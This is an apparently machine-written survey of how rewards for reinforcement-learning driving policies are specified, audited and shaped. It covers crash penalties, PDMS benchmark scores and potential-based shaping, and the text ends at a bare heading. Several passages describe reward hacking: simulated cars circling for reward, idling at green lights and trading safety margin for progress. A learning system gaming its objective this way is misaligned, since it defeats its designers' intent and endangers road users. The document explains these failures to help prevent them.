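# Specifying safe behaviour for reinforcement learning in driving and other safety-critical control

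## Learning from reward and what it means to specify safety

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, a number that scores each step of behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to raise the total. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, industrial plant, drug dosing and cars. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method's central idea as specifying what the system should aim for but not how to get there.

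That division of labour makes the method attractive but also creates its safety problem. The designer does not need to know how to handle every junction, but must define good driving in numbers, including how much worse a crash is than a late arrival.

### One drive through the training loop

The driving policy that *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained in simulation is a convenient example because its set-up is unusually simple. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and here it is a neural network with about two million parameters. Ten times per simulated second, the network receives an observation, which consists of a picture of the road from above and a few numbers such as the car's speed and the speed limit. The picture covers 78 metres ahead and 50 behind, and shows lanes, traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. The network then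 outputs an action, which is one number for steering and one for throttle or brake. The simulator moves the traffic forward by a tenth of a second and returns a reward and the next observation.

Most of the reward is for progress. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it covered in that step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the reward while the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. On a one-kilometre route, a car moving at 36 km/h covers a metre per step and earns 0.1. Colliding or running a red light subtracts 1 and ends the drive, so the car also loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. The return is the sum of the rewards over the drive, which is 100 if the car completes the route without breaking any rules.

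Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, then updates the policy using steps collected from many simulators running in parallel. It makes actions that led to better returns than expected more probable and the others less so, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. The new policy then drives in the simulators, and the loop repeats. Jaeger and colleagues ran it for 300 million steps, which is nearly a year of continuous driving at ten steps a second.

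### The objective in symbols

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probabilities *P* of reaching each next state from a given state and action, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A real car never observes the full state. For example, a parked van may hide a child. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore models driving as a partially observable process, in which the policy works from camera images, the car's speed and navigation information.

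A policy π, run from some starting point, produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one drive. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over starting conditions, traffic, and the policy's own randomness. Because J is an average, a crash in one drive out of ten thousand lowers it by only a ten-thousandth of the reward lost in that crash. Making all the other drives slightly faster can offset that loss.

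The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it gives more weight to rewards that come soon (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Jaeger and colleagues use γ = 0.99 at ten steps a second, which gives a horizon of about ten seconds. A reward one minute away then has about a quarter of one per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Their reward contains no term for arriving early because the discount already favours it. γ is therefore part of what the designer specifies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a drive as parts of the problem specification, along with the reward.

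Knox and colleagues also separate the reward from a utility function G(τ), which scores a whole trajectory. The performance of a policy is then J(π) = E[G(τ)], and in reinforcement learning without discounting, G is the sum of the step rewards. People tend to have opinions about G (this drive was better than that one), but the algorithm needs R, a number for every tenth of a second, so someone has to break G down into R. Much of what makes a drive good or bad shows up only at its end, so designers are tempted to use reward shaping, which adds reward for behaviour they think will help learning.

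### Copying an expert, and drifting off the road

Imitation learning trains a policy without a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it is often easy to demonstrate the desired behaviour when it is hard to write a reward for it. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses recorded pairs of observations and expert actions, and adjusts the policy to match the expert's actions as closely as possible.

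A policy trained to copy expert driving can run into trouble when it drives by itself, because its actions now determine what it observes next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that sits slightly off the centre of its lane. The recordings contain few examples of an expert recovering from that position, so the policy's next action is a little worse, and the deviation can grow until the car leaves the road.

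*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a copy's errors can compound. If the copy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, and the drive lasts T steps, then in the worst case the first error takes the car somewhere the expert never went and every later action is wrong too. An error can occur at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps after it, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For one minute of driving at ten steps a second, with an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 360 mistakes in 600 steps, compared with an expected 0.6 if errors did not compound.

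Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learned policy drive, has the expert supply the correct action for each state it reached, adds those answers to the data and trains the policy again. The bound falls to uTε, where u is the extra cost of one mistake if the expert took over straight afterwards. This cost is small for recoverable mistakes, such as drifting towards the kerb, but not for a collision.

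Theorists disagree about how much of this is inevitable. Foster and colleagues prove that training with a different loss, the logarithmic loss, reduces the growth from quadratic to linear in T for a deterministic expert, provided one policy serves for all time steps. In their experiment with a simulated walking robot, the gap between copy and expert did not widen with the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, a smooth, deterministic copy can suffer errors that grow exponentially with T, even in a system that damps out disturbances on its own. The paper points out that the more favourable guarantees assume a copy that reproduces the expert's exact choice most of the time, which is feasible for words or chess moves but not for a real-valued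 angle. Policies that commit to several actions at once, or that sample from a richer distribution, can avoid this worst case, and so can sufficiently varied demonstrations. Compounding error is therefore a serious risk for driving, but its size depends on the policy and the data, so the T² formula can't be used to forecast it.

### Imitate first, then fine-tune

Most recent work combines imitation and reinforcement learning. A policy first learns to copy recorded driving, and a second stage then improves it using another signal. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, treat imitation as a way to initialise a policy and reinforcement learning as a way to refine it. The second stage typically maximises expected return minus a penalty for deviating from the imitation policy, which helps preserve the driving skills already learned. *DriveFoundry*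 (2026) describes an industrial version, Xiaomi-Drive-o1, which uses general pretraining, then supervised training on trajectories, then policy optimisation on rule-based rewards.

Shi and colleagues report a gain from the second stage, reinforcement learning. They trained a vision-language model on about 3.1 million samples of expert driving, froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that corrects its planned path and speed. This took 100 million steps in 64 parallel copies of the simulator CARLA, over roughly six days. Their main test has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, with several dangerous incidents on each. Adding the small network raised the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, from 18.43 to 39.89 out of 100. It also raised the share of routes finished successfully from zero to a quarter.

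On a second benchmark, with routes of only about 150 metres, the gain nearly vanished. A version built on a slightly older model improved from 85.1 to 85.9 on these short routes, compared with 13.11 to 37.44 on the long ones. The benchmarks differ in more than length, but we would expect this pattern if the copy's errors accumulate with distance and the second stage teaches it to recover. A driving score of 39.89 is also still far below what safe driving would require.

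The second stage requires someone to specify an objective, a step that imitation had postponed. They can either write a reward or, in preference fine-tuning, judge which of two behaviours is better.

### Three failures that look alike

A car that stands still when it should drive may do so for quite different reasons.

The objective may be wrong. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier reward that only penalised collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. The system learned to drive anyway, partly because its developers had also trained it to copy human drivers. The reward was misspecified, so a better algorithm would only have learned to stay still sooner.

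The objective may also be sound but poorly optimised. Using their own progress-based reward, Jaeger and colleagues got a driving score of 21 when each update used 256 steps of experience and 38 when it used 1,024. With a more elaborate reward from an earlier system, Roach, the same increase in steps lowered the score from 34 to 2. On many routes, the car trained with Roach's reward stayed still and collected reward for good position and orientation, although driving properly would have earned more.

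The third possibility is that the policy meets situations unlike those in its training. Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, scored 89.6 on a benchmark when the other cars replayed recorded movements and 82.7 when they reacted to it. Jaeger and colleagues' policy, which learned from reward, dropped only from 91.3 to 90.6, but it had trained with both kinds of traffic. The comparison is therefore better evidence that training on a situation helps than that reward works better than imitation.

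To tell a flawed specification from poor optimisation, a designer can compare the return of the intended behaviour with that of the behaviour that emerged. The specification is at fault if the unwanted behaviour scores higher, and the optimisation is at fault if it scores lower. Real cases can involve both. Under the Roach reward, some policies learned to wait at green lights because standing at the next red one earned an easy reward for having the correct speed. In many training runs this behaviour eventually disappeared, which suggests poor optimisation. But the finished policies still slowed down before green lights, which suggests that the reward was also flawed.

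The remedy for an unsafe policy depends on the cause. More computation helps a poorly optimised policy, and broader training data helps one that meets unfamiliar situations. If the objective is wrong, stronger optimisation can do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe while highly competent pursuit of a fixed, misspecified objective ends in catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes an intermediate case in its classification, where the objective is correct but takes too many resources to evaluate often. Human judgement of driving is an example of such an objective.

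### Why control is less forgiving than a game

The rules of a game define its objective, and losing wastes only time. If a car runs over a pedestrian in the CARLA driving simulator, the simulation has to be reset, which can take up to a minute. Running over a real pedestrian can't be undone, and neither can an overdose from a drug pump. An agent learning by trial and error has to make mistakes, often across millions of interactions, so Xu and colleagues regard unrestricted exploration as unacceptable in deployed vehicles.

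Dangerous events are also rare, which makes them hard to learn from and measure. If a policy crashes once in 100,000 trips, a record of 100,000 trips has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no crash. Imitation data has the same problem, because expert drivers seldom get into dangerous situations.

Specifying safe driving also requires deciding whose interests count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that the right weighting of their interests may differ by region. They found no research on how to measure whether a given utility function suits these people. Designers mostly train a policy, look at what it does, and adjust.

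### Four views on where safety belongs

One view is that safety belongs in the reward, and that a policy trained on a good reward in enough simulation will drive safely. A second is that unsafe events should be counted separately from the reward, as a cost that the policy must keep within a limit even if exceeding it would earn more reward. A third is that safety should not depend on the learned policy at all, so a separate component, called a shield, should check each action the policy proposes and replace the unsafe ones. The fourth is that people recognise safe behaviour more reliably than they can define it, so developers should fine-tune policies on human preferences.

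Engineers combine these approaches, but their advocates disagree about whether a reward, or a set of comparisons, can express how bad a crash is. They also disagree about whether human raters notice the dangers that matter, and whether a policy will exploit a reward learned from those raters' judgements as readily as one written by hand. Other open questions are whether a policy can learn what is dangerous without causing harm in the process, and whether methods that work for language models also work for a car or a drug pump. Preference fine-tuning developed largely alongside language models. It may remove the specification problem, or only shift it from the person who writes the reward to the people who choose and judge the examples.

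## Why rewards for driving are hard to write

If safety belongs in the reward, it depends heavily on the rewards people actually write. Knox and colleagues audited such rewards for driving in 2021 and published a journal version in 2023. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus a few from specialist driving venues, for a total of 19. The latest was from 2020, so the audit doesn't cover recent work. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the full problem specification, not just the reward. Only one of the ten included all of this information, so they filled the gaps in the other nine by writing to their authors.

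They then applied eight checks to the rewards, without training anything. In the journal version, failing any of the first five indicates a flaw. These five test for unsafe reward shaping, rankings of drives that no sensible person would agree with, too much tolerance of crash risk, loopholes that policies learn to use, and missing attributes. Failing any of the other three is a warning that the reward may count one outcome twice, that its designers may have tuned it by trial and error, or that their paper may describe the task incompletely.

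### Paying for good habits

Textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes and leave the method to the learner. Reward shaping departs from that advice by rewarding behaviour thought to help learning. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. Some reward functions penalised the car for changing lanes or straying from the centre of its lane, and others rewarded it for overtaking or keeping its distance from other vehicles.

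These habits are all reasonable, but each is wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, makes the car less likely to move away from an erratic driver. Shaping may also speed up learning while lowering the best performance the policy can reach, and a designer who watches the learning curve will notice only the faster learning. Some forms of shaping are safe, notably potential-based shaping, which leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or guaranteed that the best policies would stay the same. The developers of one racing system did report that their cars missed the fastest line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

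Reward hacking means gaining reward through behaviour that the designer did not want but the reward function did not exclude. In the classic example, a car rewarded for moving forward drives in circles and collects reward indefinitely. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many driving reward functions allow similar behaviour because they give reward for speed or distance even when the car is heading away from its destination.

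Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had already noticed the obvious ones and adjusted the reward. For subtler loopholes, they suggest the method described in the previous section, comparing the return of a drive that contains the odd behaviour with the return of the same drive with that behaviour edited out.

### A crash compared with staying parked

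The simplest check in the audit compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash had the higher return in seven of those nine. The table shows four of the nine, with trips of 1 km except in the last row, which uses a 20-metre turn.

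| Reward function | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA baseline (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Hierarchical planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Occluded intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA baseline's reward adds 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that does full damage, so driving a fiftieth of a millimetre offsets the collision. CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting a pedestrian, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h regains the 100 in a fifth of a second. The hierarchical planner's reward subtracts 50 for a collision, but it subtracts far more when the car is parked, because the car is missing its target speed.

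One of the seven failures was the racing game, where safe road driving is not expected. The check also leaves out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would not make the first two rows pass, because the rewards come before the crash and discounting shrinks later amounts more.

Newer rewards can fail too. Under the 2025 reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a car that crashes halfway scores 49 (50 for progress, minus 1 for the collision), and a car that stays parked scores 0. A car trained on this reward will not necessarily crash, because a crash forfeits the other 50 points. The small penalty for a crash matters when the car cannot arrive safely, for instance in thick fog or with a failing sensor. A person might decide not to drive that day, but under this reward setting off always scores at least as well as staying parked, unless the car crashes almost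 at once.

### What a crash has to cost

Even if a reward ranks the crash below parking, it may not rank it low enough. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which attempting the trip and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Take a reward that pays 1 per kilometre, a trip of 10 km, and a charge of C for crashing. Success returns 10, a crash halfway returns 5 − C, and parking returns 0. Then

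0 = 10p + (1 − p)(5 − C), which gives p / (1 − p) = (C − 5) / 10

The left side of the second equation is the number of successful trips for each crash. Each of those trips covers 10 km and the crashed one adds another 5, so the distance driven per crash is

10 × (C − 5) / 10 + 5 = C kilometres

The indifference point does not depend on the length of the trip. With a crash penalty of 100, driving scores higher than parking for any policy that covers more than 100 km between crashes. If C is below 5, the crash scores higher than parking and there is no indifference point. A designer who will accept no more than one crash per million kilometres has to make the penalty for a crash a million times the reward for a kilometre.

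Published rewards fell far short of this. The strictest in the audit belonged to LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds. Its penalty for a collision at v metres per second was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), or about 2,300 at the car's average speed. Trips were only 40 metres long, and completing one scored about 89 more than standing still until time ran out, so about 25 successful trips made up for a crash. The indifference point was therefore one crash per 1.02 km. For the reward in the last row of the table, it was one per 110 metres.

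Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. As a lower bound they took a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose rate they estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable. The comparison is rough, since the drunk teenager's rate is an extrapolation and some crashes aren't reported to the police, but the result for LeTS-Drive would hold even if the estimate were off by a large factor.

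Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained policy crashes on most of its trips. If the penalty for each crash is a million, the algorithm will correctly learn that staying parked scores better than driving with that policy, and the car will gain no experience of driving. *DriveMind* (2025) describes milder versions of this problem among the earlier rewards it used for comparison. One penalised only collisions, like the reward in the previous section, and the cars trained on it converged to near-zero speed. Another encouraged smooth driving but included large safety penalties, and it often produced overly conservative driving.

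A second difficulty is that once the policy is good, the algorithm has to detect small differences in a very noisy return. Suppose a policy drives 10 km trips and crashes once per million kilometres, and C is a million. Almost every trip returns 10, but one in 100,000 returns about minus a million. The average return is zero, and the standard deviation is about 3,200. A policy that crashes half as often averages 5. Estimating an average with a standard error of 5 would take about 400,000 trips, or four million kilometres, and the algorithm has to make such comparisons repeatedly as it improves the policy.

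Knox and colleagues accept the problem but disagree that the penalty should stay low. They argue that the reward defines the task, which is the same even when the learner is a beginner. They propose that designers either start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The second method is also shaping, but it ends before training does. They leave it to later work to show that a policy can learn from a reward that passes the checks.

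So far, C has also stood for every kind of crash. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the most common safety term in their review is a single hand-set penalty, which is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some papers scale the penalty by speed or who was hit. Others use the damage done, which a simulator can report but is extremely hard to calculate on a real road.

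### What the other terms should measure

Getting the crash penalty right would still leave the rest of the reward to write. Knox and colleagues listed what a driving reward might need to cover, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. By their count, which they admit is subjective, each of the ten rewards left out at least one of these. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that leaving something out amounts to declaring that it doesn't matter. A car that earns reward for progress and loses none for discomfort has no reason to avoid jerky acceleration. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications with no comfort term. They also note that some papers that do cover comfort penalise hard braking, which may conflict with safety.

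Even progress is hard to reward correctly. An obvious measure is the share of the route completed, which adds up to 1 over a full trip. Knox and colleagues test this measure with two imaginary taxi services. One always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but few commuters would be indifferent between them, since a passenger left halfway may be far from both home and work. The right value of a partial trip depends on facts the car seldom has, such as whether someone going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or wants a snack.

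Many rewards also include a time penalty for each step until arrival, to discourage dawdling. If something blocks the road for long enough, the accumulated penalty for waiting can exceed the penalty for a collision, and driving into the obstacle then scores higher. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to how designers combine the terms, since each penalty may look sensible alone.

Legal penalties are hard to turn into a reward for obeying the law. They include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes time in prison, with no agreed way to measure these on one scale. They also leave out the harm that offences do to others, and if the designer adds that harm, the reward may count it again under collisions. Someone would also have to encode the traffic law of every region. Finally, if the penalty is finite, an offence is worth committing whenever the gain is larger, which is how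 some people treat parking fines but not how most people think about red lights.

Such terms can be made comparable by expressing them all in money. Knox and colleagues propose a utility function equal to the expected change in net profit, across everyone affected, that a drive causes. Some prices already exist. For example, governments put a value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a kilometre of travel were worth a total of one dollar to everyone affected, the indifference point for fatal crashes would be one per 11.6 million km. This would give designers a reason for the size of the penalty, which hand-tuned weights lack. However, it would also bring back the learning problem in full, and designers would still have to decide how to price a passenger's fear or a neighbour's lost sleep.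 Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a driving policy this way.

### Benchmark scores as rewards

Driving researchers have since found a ready-made alternative. According to Yang and colleagues, who surveyed the field in July 2026, a common form of reward is now a benchmark score used directly. The best known is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced it to compare planners on short recorded scenes. The planner sees real camera images and commits to a path for four seconds, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The score is

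PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP is progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve in the same scene. TTC, time to collision, is 0 if at any moment the car would soon hit another vehicle if it held its speed and heading. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits. The weights of 5, 5 and 2 came from the rule-based planner and an earlier competition. Equal weights would have left the top three entries of the first NAVSIM challenge in the same order.

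Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe an extended version:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new multipliers cover driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), and the new terms cover lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC). The score does not penalise a violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for example by crossing the centre line to get round an obstacle. Cao and colleagues concede that this may also excuse real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

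Researchers built both scores for evaluation, but the scores can easily be used in training too. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025), for example, uses PDMS as its reward for the planned path.

The multiplication lets PDMS pass the first check, which seven of the nine older rewards failed. In a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh a crash, but in PDMS a collision with a road user brings the whole score to 0. Hitting a static object yields at most 0.5. A car that stays parked when it could have moved gets nothing for progress and full marks for the rest, which comes to 7/12, or 0.58, so parking always scores higher than crashing.

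The second check goes less well. A flawless scene scores 1, a crash 0 and a parked car 7/12, so the indifference point is p = 7/12. A policy that drives perfectly in seven scenes out of twelve and crashes in the other five, which is one crash for every ten seconds of driving, has the same average score as one that never moves. With EPDMS the parked car scores 11/16, and the break-even share of crashes falls to five in sixteen. In both cases this share is the weight on progress divided by the sum of the weights. It fell because the designers added terms for comfort and lane keeping, and nobody seems to have chosen it as an acceptable level of risk.

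The designers made the score to rank planners on four-second scenes that they selected for difficulty, so it would be unfair to read these figures as their opinion of how bad a crash is. When the outcome of every candidate path is known, a path that hits someone always ranks last. The small penalty for a crash matters when the policy is uncertain, as it always is on the road. Suppose a cautious path achieves 60 per cent of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect, so it scores 0.83. A faster path achieves full progress but may hit a pedestrian whom the cameras can't see. Its expected score is higher as long as the chance of hitting someone is below one in six.

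*FlowR2A* (2026) shows the trade-off between progress and avoiding collisions in a trained system. Its planner takes a target score as input and generates paths to match it. When the target was raised from 0.90 to 0.95, progress rose from 75.9 to 85.1 and the no-collision score fell from 98.9 to 98.6. PDMS rose by 3.2 points, so by this measure the planner with slightly more collisions was clearly better. At a target of 1.00, the no-collision score fell further to 98.0, and PDMS also fell, to 89.6.

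Training on PDMS does improve benchmark scores. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the scores of three imitation-trained planners by 4.1 to 4.8 points, and more than half of the gain came from scenes that had scored zero because the planner caused a collision or left the road. The paper also tested planners on degraded images. One planner that had learned to handle such images before reinforcement learning handled them slightly worse afterwards. With blurred images, its scores fell by 0.58 points for time to collision and 0.28 for at-fault collisions, while its progress score rose by 0.29. These changes are small, but they mean that the policy made more progress at the expense of its safety margin when its view was impaired.

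Multiplication can also make the score change very abruptly. In an example from *VITAL* (2026), moving a path near the edge of the road by at most 7.9 centimetres raised PDMS from 0 to 100. A policy trained on such a score has a strong incentive to stay on the road, but it gets zero both for crossing the edge by a few centimetres and for running someone over. Map errors can also reduce the score to zero. *FlowR2A* reports that the check for leaving the road sometimes raises false alarms where the map has gaps between adjoining areas.

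PDMS also fails the check for missing attributes. It omits traffic lights, stop signs and fuel, as *NAVSIM* acknowledges. It also doesn't penalise the car for being hit from behind, so a planner loses little by ignoring the traffic behind it. EPDMS added traffic lights. The scores also sometimes disagree with human judges of driving.

Some evidence suggests that the scores measure driving quality. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between a reduced, two-stage version of EPDMS and performance in a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next. They do not claim a similar correlation for real vehicles. The result also doesn't establish that the score would work as a reward. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that was rare among the planners in the study, and the correlation may be weaker for such behaviour.

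### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams in the audit told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward. All eight had written down a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This fits the reward to one algorithm and usually to short training runs. A longer run, another algorithm or another town may produce behaviour that the designer never saw. It also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one used during tuning. Knox and colleagues consider the method legitimate for tuning shaping that is kept separate from the true reward, and for revising the true reward if watching a policy reveals that the original idea of good driving was wrong.

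Five years later, Yang and colleagues report that researchers who combine several rewards usually still set the weights by hand and do not always explain how the safety multipliers work. This judgement comes from reading the literature, but it agrees with the firmer evidence from Knox and colleagues, who had asked the designers. Yang and colleagues add that a combined score may rise because the policy exploits an easy component, while its driving gets no better overall.

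Rewards are now tuned for very small gains. *CARE-Drive* (2026), for example, adds a bonus for progress to PDMS and compares several bonus sizes on the full test set. The best size scored 88.84, compared with 88.74 without the bonus, and doubling it lowered the score to slightly below 88.74. When *NAVSIM* trained one of its own planners with three random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. Choosing the bonus size on the test set also makes the result look better than it would on new scenes.

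Some researchers now try to avoid combining everything into one number before training. *HAD* (2026) compared using PDMS as a single reward with giving each component its own training signal. With separate signals, EPDMS rose from 87.8 to 88.6, with slightly better scores for collisions and staying on the road and slightly less progress. Shifts like this one can't be seen in the single number. On a March 2026 leaderboard that Cao and colleagues reproduce, the planner with the highest EPDMS scored 36 out of 100 on one of the two comfort measures in the first stage of the test, and 30 in the second.

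## The view that a good reward and enough simulation suffice

A good driving reward may still be possible despite the faults in published ones. Jaeger and colleagues think designers made their rewards too complicated, and that a reward for completing the route, with penalties for infractions, works once training is large enough. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, put more weight on scale. The policy they trained at Apple drove 1.6 billion km in simulation and learned to merge, yield and find a way round blocked roads without seeing a human drive. If this view is right, safe driving needs no separate safety mechanism, because crashing loses reward and a learner with enough experience will find ways to avoid it.

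### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Designers who want to reward only outcomes may still need to add smaller rewards to guide the learner, and they have had a safe way to do this since 1999. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how such rewards can go wrong. In his example, a bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more than 100 points by repeating this and never reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards its goal and lost none for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around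 its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, the bonus is 3 for a move forward and −3 for a move back. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

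The same cancellation happens over any drive. The discounted bonuses for three steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted bonuses are added up over a drive, every potential between the first and the last cancels. If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever a drive ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the car started and not on how it drove. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form can make a worse policy earn the highest return in some environment.

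If a designer turned the common penalty for straying from the centre of the lane into a potential, the car would lose reward when it left the centre but get it all back, allowing for discounting, by the end of the drive, so swerving would not reduce its total reward.

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) showed that adding such a bonus has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ to the starting estimates and leaving the bonus out. The potential is therefore only a first guess at how good each state is, and a poor guess can slow learning down badly. This may be why the method is less common than its guarantee would suggest. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used direct shaping, which has no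 such guarantee.

The guarantee also preserves any faults in the original reward. If that reward accepts a crash every 100 km, so does the shaped one.

### Paying for the route and little else

Many driving rewards compute a desired speed, position and orientation from handwritten rules and reward the car for matching them. Jaeger and colleagues prefer to leave these hints out, because a policy that drove better than the rules would lose reward, so the rules limit how well it can perform. Researchers had tried simpler rewards before, but these succeeded only on roads without other traffic. In traffic they seemed to give the learner too little feedback, so designers added more terms.

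The earlier experiment, in which larger batches improved results with the simple reward and ruined them with Roach's, suggests another explanation. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches smooth the updates, which makes a policy more likely to get stuck in mediocre behaviour if the reward allows it. Large batches let many simulators collect experience in parallel, so a reward that fails with them can't benefit from scale. With the simple reward, going from 10 million to 300 million steps raised the driving score from 31 to 64. Earlier work with PPO had used between 1 million and 10 million steps.

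The simple reward has a finite total, so the car can't collect it indefinitely. A crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, so the explicit penalty can be small enough that a policy early in training still sets off. The reward is also designed so that the behaviour that maximises it maximises the benchmark's driving score.

That last principle ties the reward to the benchmark's definition of good driving, which varies between benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, does not penalise it at all.

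The score of 64 was far better than Roach's 22 and the 7 of Think2Drive, another system trained by reinforcement learning. It was only slightly better than the 62 of PlanT, which learned by imitation, and below the 73 of PDM-Lite, a planner written entirely as rules. PDM-Lite has an unfair advantage because it reads from the simulator which dangerous incident is coming. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4. But it hit other vehicles half as often. On nuPlan, too, a rule-based planner scored about 1.5 points higher than the learned policy. These results support the claim that simple rewards scale better than shaped ones, but they don't show that a simple reward is enough for safety, even in a simulator that supplies perfect information about the surroundings.

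Moving to nuPlan also required a change to the reward. Its simulations always last 15 seconds, so a car that finished its route early could earn no more reward and had no incentive to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for every moment the car survived. They noticed the problem before it did any harm, but it shows that even a reward with one main term depends on details of the simulator.

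### A trillion steps of traffic

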